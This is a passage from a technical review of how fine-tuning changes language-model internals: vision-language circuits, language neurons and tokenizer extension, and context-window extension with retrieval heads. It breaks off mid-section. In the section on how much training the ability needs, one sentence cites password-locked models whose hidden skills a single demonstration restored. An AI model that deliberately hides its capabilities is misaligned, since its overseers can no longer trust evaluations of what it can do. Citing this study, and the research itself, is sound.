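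| Layer | Relation | Questions on that relation | General questions about pictures | Same relation, random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | above | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 11 | across from | −12.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 9 | below | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 14 | at the right side of | −10.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| 12 | left of | −9.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| 18 | beside | −8.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The tuned model clearly uses these directions for spatial relations, but the tests are biased toward large effects because each feature was tested on questions from the examples that activated it most.

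To find the heads that drive the features, they used a fast approximation of activation patching that replaces the patch vectors with their average over many pictures. A small group of heads in the middle layers had most of the influence. Heads 1 and 18 of layer 13 ranked near the top for both the "in front of" and "at the back of" features, and head 1 attended to the relevant parts of the picture in questions about what is on top of what. For the "above" feature in layer 7, the top head was in layer 5.

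These results don't show that tuning created the heads or the features. The original Llama can read sentences about a cup on top of a book, so it probably already had some representation of "on top of" and heads that help produce it. Removing the same directions from the original Llama while it reads descriptions of scenes would test whether tuning connected pictures to existing spatial features or made new ones.

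### Image and text versions of the same task

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B the same tasks in image and text form. In one task, the models counted objects, such as bananas, in a picture or in a written list. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. All three models usually do better on the text versions.

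For each version, they found the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 80%. The components were individual attention heads and MLP neurons, each at a particular token. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of the components and the image circuits contained 15%. They then split each circuit by the section of the prompt where its components act, and swapped one of these parts between the image and text circuits.

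| Part of the prompt | Components shared | Effect of exchanging the parts |
|---|---|---|
| The data (picture or text) | Almost none | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Little effect |
| The last token, where the answer begins | 38% | Little effect |

The shared percentages use the overlap measure described earlier, adjusted so that 0% is the overlap expected by chance. The average across whole circuits was 18%. The two versions therefore use different components even to process an identical question, but those components do much the same job. The only difference in function is between processing the picture and processing the written data.

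Patch vectors do become more similar to the vectors of the matching text, but mostly in later layers, after other tokens have collected information from them. Nikankin and colleagues therefore recorded the patch vectors in a later layer, ran the model again, and inserted them in an earlier layer. They call this back-patching. It resembles the self-patching that helped models combine new facts. Back-patching raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap to the text versions. The gains ranged from 0.3 points on facts in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 points on mood in Pixtral.

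These figures may be somewhat high because they are for the pair of layers that worked best. Back-patching text vectors gave smaller gains in about 79% of cases, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the late change in the patch vectors and not just from extra processing.

### Tracing a picture through Gemma 3

Circuit tracing gives a closer view of the same process. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, replaced each MLP layer of Gemma-3-4B with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what an MLP layer does to its input, using only a few active features at a time. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one:

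contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

A feature with strength 2 and a connection weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the later feature. People then group features with similar roles by hand to get a readable circuit.

Features that represent both how something looks and what it means appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. Some features in higher layers still grouped things by appearance, such as sea otters, seals and beavers. For a picture of "1+2", the middle layers contained features for the visual form of "3", so part of the addition may happen before the model represents the problem as text. Yang and colleagues caution that they often cannot tell whether such a feature helps calculate the result or only represents it.

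A patching test shows that visual features in the middle layers can affect later features and the answer, as one would expect from Nikankin's exchangeable parts. On a picture of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet", the researchers suppressed the middle-layer features for Mars and activated those that a picture of Earth had produced. Later features and the answer then changed to Earth. The evidence comes from a few examples in one model, and the tests ran on a version with transcoders, which only approximates the original model.

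### Separate circuits in shared layers

Palacios found that pictures and text come together in the middle layers, whereas Nikankin found mostly separate components and Yang found separate features past the middle of the network. These results are more compatible than they appear, because the studies looked at units of different sizes. Palacios skipped and trained whole layers, each with dozens of heads and thousands of neurons. A picture and a list can use different neurons in the same layer that still write similar vectors to the residual stream.

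The studies also looked at different tokens. Palacios measured the similarity between pictures and captions at the last token, after it had collected information from the rest of the prompt. Nikankin found almost no shared components at the tokens of the picture and the list. In the banana example, the model could recognise bananas in patches with one set of components and in words with another, and still arrive at a similar vector for "three" at the last token, which the remaining layers would turn into an answer.

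The low overlap at the last token, 38% of components, is harder to explain because both versions need the same answer there. The model may have several components that can do the same job, as Nikankin and colleagues suggest. The circuit search may also be unstable, as Makou and colleagues found for word copying. Comparing two circuits found with different sets of text prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the search.

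Separate circuits for images and text also don't prove that fine-tuning built one of them. According to Nikankin and colleagues, such circuits exist both in Gemma 3, whose language model was trained on images from the start, and in Qwen2-VL, whose language model began as text-only. A frozen language model like Venhoff's could have them too. All of its heads and neurons date from text pretraining, but patch vectors may activate different ones than words do.

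## Learning a new language or script

The training data of a mostly English base model usually includes some Hindi or Japanese, and continual pretraining can make the model much better at such languages. This training may build separate mechanisms for the new language or connect the language to mechanisms that already work for English.

### Tokens for an unfamiliar script

The first obstacle is the tokenizer. Computers store each character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, as three bytes. If a tokenizer has no token for a character, it uses one token per byte. Most current tokenizers cover some Devanagari, but not much. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) found Devanagari in only 1,569 of the 131,072 tokens of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B.

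Long token sequences take more compute to process and leave less room for other text, so developers often add tokens for common words and word parts, which is called vocabulary extension. Joshi and colleagues added 25,600 Hindi tokens to Nemotron, which lowered the average from 1.95 to 1.25 tokens per Hindi word. Other developers have adapted models to Chinese, Japanese, Finnish and Korean in the same way.

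The gain depends on how the tokenizer cuts text into chunks before it looks up any tokens. Many tokenizers define a chunk as an unbroken run of letters. The Unicode standard classes Devanagari vowel signs as marks, not letters, so these tokenizers cut words at every vowel sign. For example, they cut the two Nepali words for "government of Nepal" into six chunks. New tokens learned in the usual way, by merging neighbouring pieces, cannot cross these cuts.

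Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, found that Qwen3 uses 4.42 times as many tokens for a Nepali text as for its English version. Adding merged tokens alone cannot bring that ratio below about 2.2. After Chaudhary also changed the rule that splits text before tokens are merged, and added 32,000 tokens, the ratio fell to 1.01.

### New rows in the embedding matrices

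Each added token needs a new row in both the input matrix and the output matrix. The input row is the vector the model starts from when it reads the token, and the output row determines the token's score when the model predicts the next one. The base model had no such rows, so the developer has to choose starting values for them.

The simplest good choice uses the tokens into which the old tokenizer would have split the new one:

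e(new) = Σᵢ wᵢ e(sᵢ)

Here e(sᵢ) is the row of the old piece sᵢ, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If a six-character token is made of old pieces of three, two and one characters, equal weights give each piece 1/3, while weights by length give them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Averaging also shortens vectors. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71. A developer can correct this by rescaling the new row to a length typical of existing rows.

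Joshi and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of setting the new rows. The best method used equal weights and rescaling for the input rows, and weights based on length for the output rows. A common default starts every new row close to the average of all existing rows. The best method reached a similar loss to the default in less than a sixth of the training steps. After 500 steps, it was more accurate on a set of Hindi questions than the default was after 3,500. The loss before training did not predict which method would do best, but a 50-step trial did.

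The head start suggests that the old pieces already carried useful information about the new tokens. The effect of the starting values also depends on the base model. *HYPEROFA* (2025) reports that they made little difference for XLM-R, which was pretrained on many languages, but helped models based on RoBERTa, which was pretrained on English.

Better tokens did not make a better model in Chaudhary's experiments. He continued pretraining Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B on 1 GB of Nepali and 1 GB of English, with three tokenizers: the original one, one with standard new tokens, and one with the new cutting rule and new tokens. Because the tokenizers produce different numbers of tokens, he compared the models by bits per byte:

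bits per byte = −(1/B) Σₜ log₂ P(tokenₜ)

B is the length of the text in bytes, and fewer bits per byte is better. If a model gives a six-byte token a probability of 1/4, the token takes two bits to encode, or 0.33 bits per byte.

On new Nepali text, both models scored better with their original tokenizer than with 32,000 rows added for new tokens. With the same training text, the new cutting rule did slightly worse than standard extension, by 0.025 bits per byte in Llama and 0.012 in Qwen, though training took 26% fewer steps. The training runs were small, and a longer run might favour the new tokens. New rows are clearly an addition to the pretrained model, but a model can learn a language without them.

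### Neurons that respond to one language

Researchers have looked for the new language mostly in the model's neurons. In the key–value picture of an MLP layer, a neuron is one number in the key, and the layer adds the neuron's value vector to the residual stream when that number is large. A common method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), finds neurons that are active mainly in one language. It measures how often a neuron is active on text in each language, scales these rates to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy H, the measure Ou and colleagues applied to circuit edges. A neuron that is active on 60% of Korean tokens and 1% of tokens in each of nine other languages has an H of about 0.67. If it were equally active in all ten languages, its H would be 2.30. The method usually keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest H.

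Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* that many neurons respond to several languages but not to all. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems in ten languages, the average non-English language had 613 neurons of its own and shared 2,006 with some of the others. English had only 46 of its own and shared 603. They suggest that most of the neurons for English also respond to nearly every other language, so they count as general.

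One study found language neurons mostly in the early and late layers of its model, with almost none in the middle. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found them mainly in the later layers of three other models. These counts describe where a model treats languages differently but not how, because a neuron's activity does not reveal its function.

### A shared space in the middle layers

The gap in the middle fits the widely held view that the early layers turn the input into a form that depends little on its language, the middle layers work with that form, and the late layers turn the result into the output language.

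Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's last step too early. For the vector h(ℓ) after layer ℓ, it computes

token = argmax softmax(W_U · norm(h(ℓ)))

where W_U is the output matrix and norm is the usual rescaling before it. The result is the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. When the mostly English model Llama translates from French to Japanese, the middle layers favour the English word and only the late ones the Japanese word. The lens has to express every vector as a token, though, and a vector for a concept that belongs to no language may simply be closest to an English word.

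In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) compared Llama-3-8B's internal vectors for the same 1,000 sentences in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. The vectors for the five languages formed separate groups in the early layers, moved closer together in the middle layers, and separated again in the final layers. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully joined it, so the five languages only partly share a space.

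They then looked for the neurons that cause this movement. Each neuron's score was

score = average of [cos(h + αv, C) − cos(h, C)]

where h is the vector just before the MLP layer, αv is what the neuron adds to it, and C is the centre of the group towards which the vector should move. If the cosine similarity rises from 0.60 to 0.61 when the neuron's output is added, the neuron scores 0.01. For the early and middle layers, C was the average of the English vectors and those of the other language.

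Switching off the top 1,000 neurons, 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced the similarity gap between sentence pairs with the same meaning and unrelated pairs. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Some of the reduction is expected because the top neurons were chosen for pulling the two languages together, but if they did so regardless of meaning, that would not explain why the gap shrank.

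### Whether adaptation moves the shared middle

Swallow is a version of Llama with further pretraining on Japanese. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama, Swallow and LLM-jp, a model pretrained from the start on English and Japanese. The models translated French words into Japanese, repeated Japanese words and filled gaps in Japanese sentences. Llama's middle layers favoured English, while Swallow's gave Japanese a noticeable probability. LLM-jp's middle layers gave English almost no probability when the task was entirely in Japanese.

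Continual pretraining therefore seems to have changed the middle layers as well as the layers that process Japanese input and produce Japanese output. But Swallow's developers also added Japanese tokens to its vocabulary. The lens can detect a word more easily when it has a single token, so part of the shift may come from the new rows of the output matrix.

The adapted model also still reasons better in English than in Japanese. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) tested a newer Swallow, based on Llama 3.1, on school mathematics problems in 11 languages. It solved 58.6% when it reasoned in English and 53.0% when it reasoned in Japanese. Even on the Japanese problems, it solved 66.4% with English reasoning and 60.0% with Japanese reasoning. LLM-jp did better when it reasoned in Japanese, with 49.2% against 43.7% in English. A model can evidently use Japanese in its middle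 layers and still depend more on what it learned in English, although the middle-layer and reasoning results came from different generations of Swallow.

The language that the lens shows in the middle layers is also a poor guide to performance. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) put long passages in other languages before translation and general-knowledge questions to disrupt the language of the middle layers. Models that kept to one language in those layers did not always answer best.

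In a model that learns two languages from the start, the part shared by both languages develops later. *How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a small LLM-jp model at each of six points during pretraining. It classed a feature as English or Japanese if at least 90% of the texts that activated it most were in that language.

At first, most features responded to random tokens in both languages. By the middle of training, more were specific to English or Japanese. Later, the share of features that responded to both languages rose again, but these now responded to text with the same meaning in either language, such as passages that define a term. The model seems to have learned each language separately before it connected them.

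In continual pretraining, by contrast, the base model already has features for most concepts, learned mainly from English. It could learn to map Japanese words directly to those features, without first forming a separate set for Japanese. Running the same analysis on Swallow's checkpoints would show whether it does.

### Language neurons before and after training

Zhang and colleagues compared a model before and after a shorter kind of training that rewarded answers in other languages when a translation model scored them as close to the English answer. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on mathematics in all ten languages, so this training improved existing skills.

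Training on Chinese and German raised accuracy across the ten languages from 57.8% to 63.6%. Accuracy in Swahili, which was not in this training, rose from 50.4% to 59.2%. On average, the two trained languages lost 37 language-specific neurons and gained 232 shared ones, and the other languages changed by almost the same amounts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training increased the use of neurons that several languages share.

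These changes are roughly within the method's normal variation. After training in all nine non-English languages, 95.6% of the language-specific neurons and 92.1% of the partly shared ones were the same as before. When the researchers kept the model fixed and used different mathematics problems, the overlaps were 80.7% and 92.3%.

*PolyFact* (2026) found a larger shift in OLMo-2-7B, which it trained to recall facts consistently across languages. Supervised fine-tuning left the numbers of language-specific neurons almost unchanged. With GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, the number of English-specific neurons rose from 1,671 to 2,310, while the number for Bengali fell from 424 to 271 and for Swahili from 337 to 232. The 639 additional English-specific neurons were already in the model before reinforcement learning. Because LAPE usually labels a fixed share of neurons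 as language-specific, a higher count for English lowers the total for other languages.

### Training only a few neurons or heads

If a model's ability in a language depends on a few neurons, training only those neurons should improve it. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this for Korean. They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed its layer's output, and kept those that mattered for all Korean inputs. They then fine-tuned 100 of these neurons in the early layers on mathematics solutions that began in English, then mixed in Korean, and ended in Korean.

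The table shows the percentage of Korean problems solved on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 31.2 | 66.4 | 50.4 |
| LoRA | 69.1 | 40.4 | 70.2 | 61.8 |
| Continual pretraining | 74.5 | 44.9 | 76.3 | 66.6 |
| 100 Korean neurons | 74.9 | 47.3 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
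| Same problems in English, for comparison | 79.5 | 48.1 | 81.4 | 68.9 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the training connected Korean input to reasoning the models already had in English. The models already solved most GSM8K problems in Korean, and the few neurons trained could hardly hold a new ability to do mathematics. Switching off 100 such neurons in Llama cut its success at correcting mistakes in Korean solutions from 34.7% to 8.8%, while switching off 100 random ones made no difference. All the training methods used the same solutions, but the comparison lacks a matching control that trains 100 random neurons on them.

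*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) ran that control when it fine-tuned language neurons for XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Training its English neurons gave Llama 3.1 a score of 80.2% in Vietnamese, and training its Vietnamese neurons gave 80.1%. Training random neurons gave similar results, and none of these models improved on the original. The two studies differ in their tasks and in how they chose neurons, and Llama may have had less to gain on XNLI. Together they show that the method can work, but not that it works because the neurons are specific to a language.

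Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for attention heads in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*. They found the heads that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct used to judge whether Indonesian texts were positive, negative or neutral. They then trained about 63 of the model's 512 heads on at most 100 examples from one of four related languages, including Javanese and Acehnese. Average accuracy in these languages rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 55.3% when they trained the whole model.

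Training the same number of random heads outside the circuit gave 53.6%. Switching off the circuit's heads hurt the Indonesian task far more than switching off the random ones, so the circuit mattered for the original skill, but the model didn't need it for the new languages. Training selected heads had the advantage of preserving other skills. Accuracy at sorting Indonesian texts by topic was 69.3% afterwards, compared with 12.2% after training the whole model. Nur'aini and colleagues describe the method as a way to adapt an existing capability, not to create one.

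### Native and romanised script

Researchers can separate the effects of language and script by comparing text in a language's native script with the same language written in Latin letters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found little overlap between the language-specific neurons for the two forms. Even removing the accents from the romanised text changed many of the language-specific neurons. Some neurons that researchers classify as specific to Hindi may therefore be specific to its script, Devanagari.

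The two scripts are less separate in the layers near the output. *RomanLens* (2025) used the logit lens on languages with non-Latin scripts and found romanised pieces of the next word in the last six or seven layers, before the native script appeared. When the model had to answer in Latin letters, the target word emerged one or two layers earlier than in native script. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) found that romanised pieces of the word also came first with Devanagari. This suggests that a model can write in a non-Latin script partly by converting a Latin form in its final layers.

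If so, learning a new script could require little more than a way to read it in the early layers and a new conversion step in the late layers. But these studies examined models after training and did not follow one model as it learned a script.

### Where the evidence stops

The strongest signs that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms come from light training in languages the starting model could already read, such as training 100 neurons for Korean or a short run of preference training in nine languages. These experiments are unlikely to show new mechanisms forming, even if heavier training would produce them. New mechanisms are more likely to form during continual pretraining on billions of tokens, but the comparison of Llama with Swallow, which covers that case, relies on the logit lens. That method shows what a vector resembles but not how the model uses it.

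A stronger test would start with a base model that cannot read the language even when the prompt contains examples. Researchers could find the transfer neurons, as Tezuka and Inoue did in one finished model, both before and after continual pretraining, and then restore those neurons' original weights in the adapted model. If the model could still read the language, the training must have created another route into the shared space. If it could not, they would still need to check whether those neurons already did the same job for other languages. The test should use the original tokenizer so that new tokens don't affect the result. Models in Chaudhary's small runs also learned best with the original tokenizer.

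## Reading longer texts: context-window extension

Developers also use continual pretraining to lengthen a model's context window, the number of tokens it can process at once. Meta's first LLaMA models had a window of 2,048 tokens, and Llama 2 had 4,096, or roughly 3,000 English words. Fine-tuned versions can process texts up to 32 times as long. The base models fail badly on such texts, mainly because of the way they represent position.

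### Position as rotation

When an attention head compares a query with a key, the vectors alone do not tell it how far apart the two tokens are. Most open models add this information with rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by the angle m × θⱼ. Here m is the token's position in the text, and

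θⱼ = 10,000^(−2j/d)

is the speed of pair j in a vector of d numbers.

The query and key both rotate, so rotation affects their attention score only through the difference between their angles. Suppose a pair of coordinates turns by 0.1 radians per token and is (1, 0) in both the query and the key before rotation. If the query is at position 5 and the key at position 3, the angles differ by 0.2, and the pair adds cos 0.2 ≈ 0.98 to the score. At positions 1,005 and 1,003 it adds the same amount. Attention therefore depends on the content of the tokens and the distance between them.

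In Llama-2-7B, each head has 64 pairs. The fastest completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Fast pairs help distinguish neighbouring tokens, and slow pairs help distinguish distances of thousands of tokens.

### Why longer texts break the model

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaMA failing to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is at position 2,900. If only the distance between tokens mattered, the model should still be able to use evidence that close.

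Their explanation starts from the attention score, which is a sum of waves, one for each pair. Pretraining keeps this sum within a useful range for distances up to 2,048 but does not cover longer distances. Chen and colleagues fitted such sums to random points with values between about −1 and 1 at distances up to 2,048. Beyond that distance, the fitted curves could exceed 8,000. A single score that large can disable a head, because the head's attention shares add up to 1 and one distant token would receive nearly all of the attention.

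LLaMA-7B's perplexity on books rose from 7.2 with 2,048 tokens of text to more than 1,000 with 4,096, which is comparable to that of an untrained model.

### Dividing the positions

Position interpolation squeezes the longer text into the range of positions that the model already knows:

new position = m × L / L′

where L is the old window and L′ the new one. To extend a model from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it divides every position by eight, so the model treats position 30,000 as 3,750. A distance of 100 tokens becomes 12.5. The model has never seen half a token of distance, but the waves are smooth, so the score at 12.5 is close to the scores at 12 and 13. Chen and colleagues calculated that the worst possible deviation is about 600 times smaller than the corresponding bound for distances beyond the window.

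The change adds no weights. When they applied it to LLaMA-7B for a window of 8,192 tokens, perplexity was below 20 before any training. After 200 training steps it was better than the original model's at 2,048 tokens, and after 1,000 steps it was 6.95. The choice of training text made little difference, and they suggest that the model was only adapting to the new window and did not need new knowledge.

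They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on longer texts without changing the formula. After 10,000 steps, its perplexity was 7.69 at 8,192 tokens, worse than its 7.21 at 2,048, and they estimate that its usable window grew only to about 2,560 tokens. Dividing the positions worked far better with a tenth as much training.

The model's internal vectors change in a similar way. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) reports that extension methods stretch the positional parts of these vectors by roughly the same factor as the window.

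### Slowing only some of the pairs

Dividing all positions by eight also makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, because the fastest pair now turns by an eighth of a radian per token instead of a whole one. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by slowing only the slower pairs. With its settings for Llama-2-7B, the 21 fastest pairs keep their speed, the 18 slowest, which never complete a turn within 4,096 tokens, slow down by the full factor, and the 25 in between slow down by part of it. YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant, about 1.46 for an eightfold extension, so that attention concentrates more on the best matches.

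A related method, NTK-aware scaling, replaces the 10,000 in the formula for the speeds with a larger number, about 83,000 for an eightfold extension. This slows the slowest pairs most and leaves the fastest pair unchanged. A "dynamic" version adjusts the number to the length of each text.

Peng and colleagues compared the training time of several extended models with seven billion parameters:

| Method | New window | Training time in GPU-hours |
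|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation (Chen and colleagues) | 16,000 | 640 |
| YaRN | 64,000 | 256 |
| YaRN, with a second round of training | 128,000 | 384 |
| NTK-aware scaling (a 2023 model by Xiong and colleagues) | about 50,000 | 64,000 |

The second round of YaRN training shows how much the formula contributes. Peng and colleagues set the formula for 128,000 tokens and trained for 200 more steps, still on texts of 64,000 tokens. Perplexity at 128,000 tokens fell from more than 10 to 2.37. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on short questions, fell slightly, from 43.8% in the original Llama 2 to 41.7%.

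### The methods compared on equal terms

These results come from different models and training data. In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) used each method to extend the same Llama-2-7B model from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, training on the same one billion tokens of text. They also included methods that need no training, such as Self-Extend, which keeps exact distances for nearby tokens and gives each group of distant tokens a shared distance within the original window.

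In the needle-in-a-haystack test, the model must repeat one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. RULER averages accuracy over 13 tasks, including finding several hidden items, following a chain of references and combining information from many places. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Method | Needle test | RULER, 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
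| Unchanged Llama-2-7B | – | 81 | – | – | – | – |
| Dynamic NTK, no training | 19 | 81 | 44 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-Extend, no training | 26 | 65 | 51 | 44 | 30 | 9 |
| Position interpolation | 42 | 85 | 76 | 70 | 58 | 0 |
| YaRN | 47 | 79 | 66 | 54 | 37 | 0 |
| Dynamic NTK | 84 | 87 | 78 | 70 | 59 | 46 |

Changing the formula alone is not enough for dynamic NTK, which failed almost completely at 32,000 tokens until it was trained. But Self-Extend scored 30% at that length without changing the base model's weights. It also predicted 32,000-token stretches of books slightly better than the base model predicted 4,000-token ones (perplexity 6.11 against 6.30). So the base model can already make some use of text far beyond its window when it receives positions it can handle.

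The zeros at 64,000 tokens probably occur because position interpolation with a factor of eight maps position 60,000 to 7,500, which is still outside the range the base model was trained on. Dynamic NTK, which increases its factor with the length of the text, kept working.

In Lu and colleagues' tests, YaRN did worse than position interpolation on RULER, although it did better in Peng's own tests. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed training recipe may favour some methods.

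### How much training the ability needs

In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that a base model has mostly acquired the ability to use information anywhere in a long text before its context window is extended. They contrast this with the Xiong project, which continued pretraining on about 400 billion tokens, as if the ability had to be added.

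Fu and colleagues raised the base in RoPE's formula and trained Llama-2-7B on texts of 80,000 tokens. After 500 million tokens of training, the model could find the needle in most positions within that length. After five billion, it could also do this in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and it scored 88.0% overall, compared with 87.1% for GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. Training on ten billion tokens made it slightly worse on texts longer than 80,000 tokens. None of the training examples was a retrieval task, which they take as a sign that the model could already retrieve information before this training.

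That inference is weaker than it looks, because training on ordinary long documents does reward retrieval. When a novel mentions a character again after 200 pages, a model that can look back predicts the name better. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the share of long documents from about 30% to 70% within each type of source made the model much better at the needle test, although its loss hardly changed. If training only had to adjust the model to new positions, that share should matter less. And 500 million tokens, though tiny next to pretraining, is far more than the single demonstration that often restored hidden skills in Greenblatt's password-locked models.

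The base model's performance is stronger evidence for Fu's hypothesis than the training budget is. Llama-2-7B scored 81% on RULER within its original context window, so it could already find and combine information in shorter texts.

### The heads that retrieve

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that do this and compared them before and after extension. As a model repeats the needle, a head counts as copying a token if it attends most to that token in the needle and the model then writes the same token. Each head's score is

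retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g the set that the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads did so in any model.

Base Llama-2-7B was compared with Fu's version, which extends the context window to 80,000 tokens. Across all heads, retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between base models and their fine-tuned variants, but below 0.1 between models from different families. The heads that retrieve in the extended model are thus largely the ones that already did so in the base model, and chat training also left them in place.

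This is better evidence of reuse than the small amount of training is. It also avoids a weakness of the comparison of emergent heads after reasoning training, because every model performed the same kind of copying task. But a correlation of 0.8 leaves room for changes, especially among the weaker heads, and it compares what the heads copy, not how much the answer depends on them.

Wu and colleagues tested that dependence within each model. Switching off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50%, while switching off random heads had much less effect. With just the strongest heads off, models repeated only part of the needle. On questions about recent news articles, switching off retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct reduced the score by up to 23%. A stricter test of reuse would identify the retrieval heads in the base model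 and switch off the same heads in the extended model.

### Keeping attention focused

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, examined attention in Llama-2-7B on 8,000 tokens. The attention pattern fluctuated widely with the original formula, but with position interpolation, YaRN or NTK-aware scaling it returned to roughly the pattern the model has on 2,000 tokens. The researchers conclude that the methods work by preserving the original attention pattern. Within the old window, YaRN and NTK-aware scaling left attention almost unchanged, while position interpolation altered it considerably, as expected from a method that slows the fast pairs.

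Models that preserved the pattern still missed the needle in longer texts, often where attention had high entropy, meaning that heads spread it over many tokens. Zhong and colleagues suspected that models had learned to focus among a few thousand tokens and now had to do so among tens of thousands. They trained one model on texts of 4,000 tokens and another on texts of 32,000, with NTK-aware scaling and the same total number of tokens. The first hardly changed. The second found the needle much more often, and its entropy at about 64,000 tokens was generally below 5, equivalent to an even spread over about 150 tokens if they used natural logarithms.

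The model therefore learns something from long training texts that the formula does not supply. More focused attention may explain the better retrieval, but attention entropy might also fall simply because the model has found the needle.

### Slow pairs and retrieval heads in newer models

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, studied Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models with seven or eight billion parameters. Between 4% and 9% of their heads attended to the needle when the model answered. In OLMo-2, switching off all 87 of these heads lowered accuracy from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5, switching off the heads that attended to the needle lowered accuracy to 58%.

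The more informative experiment set the slowest 32 of the 128 rotating numbers to zero in each of OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads, which lowered accuracy to 18%. Zeroing 32 random ones instead left it at 98%. The effect had the same direction in all five models Bayram tested this way, including Gemma-2 and Mistral. YaRN and NTK-aware scaling adjust these slowly rotating numbers most, so extending the window seems to recalibrate a signal that the retrieval heads already use.

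Bayram also followed OLMo-2 through pretraining. The number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 for the first two trillion tokens and then rose about 3.5-fold. So training can turn more heads into retrieval heads, but in this run it took hundreds of times as much text as Fu's extension used.

The study is limited because Bayram worked alone, used a simplified version of Wu's score, and followed a single pretraining run. A stricter score identified a partly different set of heads, although in the two models where Bayram tried both scores, the slow pairs mattered with each. The study compares families of models rather than a base model with its own extended version, so Wu's correlation remains the most direct evidence that extension keeps the same heads.

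### Where extended models still fail

Copying a sentence is the easiest use of a long text. In Lu's comparison, even the best method's score on RULER fell from 87% at 4,000 tokens to 59% at 32,000, a length included in its training. On questions about whole books, Fu and colleagues' 7B model scored 27.4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 37.4, although the two were about equal on the needle test, which only requires copying a sentence from the text.

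Extension can also damage skills on shorter texts. On the two code-completion tasks in LongBench, a benchmark whose texts average about 7,500 tokens, the unchanged Llama-2-7B scored 68 and 62. After training with dynamic NTK, it scored 57 and 49, and position interpolation and YaRN lowered the scores by similar amounts. Self-Extend, which doesn't change the weights, scored 68 and 60, so the extra training probably caused the losses.

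Models may score lower on long texts partly because they have difficulty focusing among more tokens, and Zhong's results suggest that training on longer texts can reduce this difficulty. But tasks that chain or combine facts need more than retrieval. Wu's comparison of base and extended models covers only copying, so it doesn't show whether training on long texts builds any new mechanism for those tasks.

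## New directions in the weight matrices after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes only a model's weights, so researchers can also look for new structure in the weight matrices without first finding a circuit. LoRA often adds strong directions that resemble none of the base model's. Full fine-tuning usually does not, even when it learns the same task equally well, so it is doubtful that a new direction amounts to a new mechanism.

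### Singular vectors and the test for an intruder

Singular value decomposition finds the simple pieces that add up to a weight matrix:

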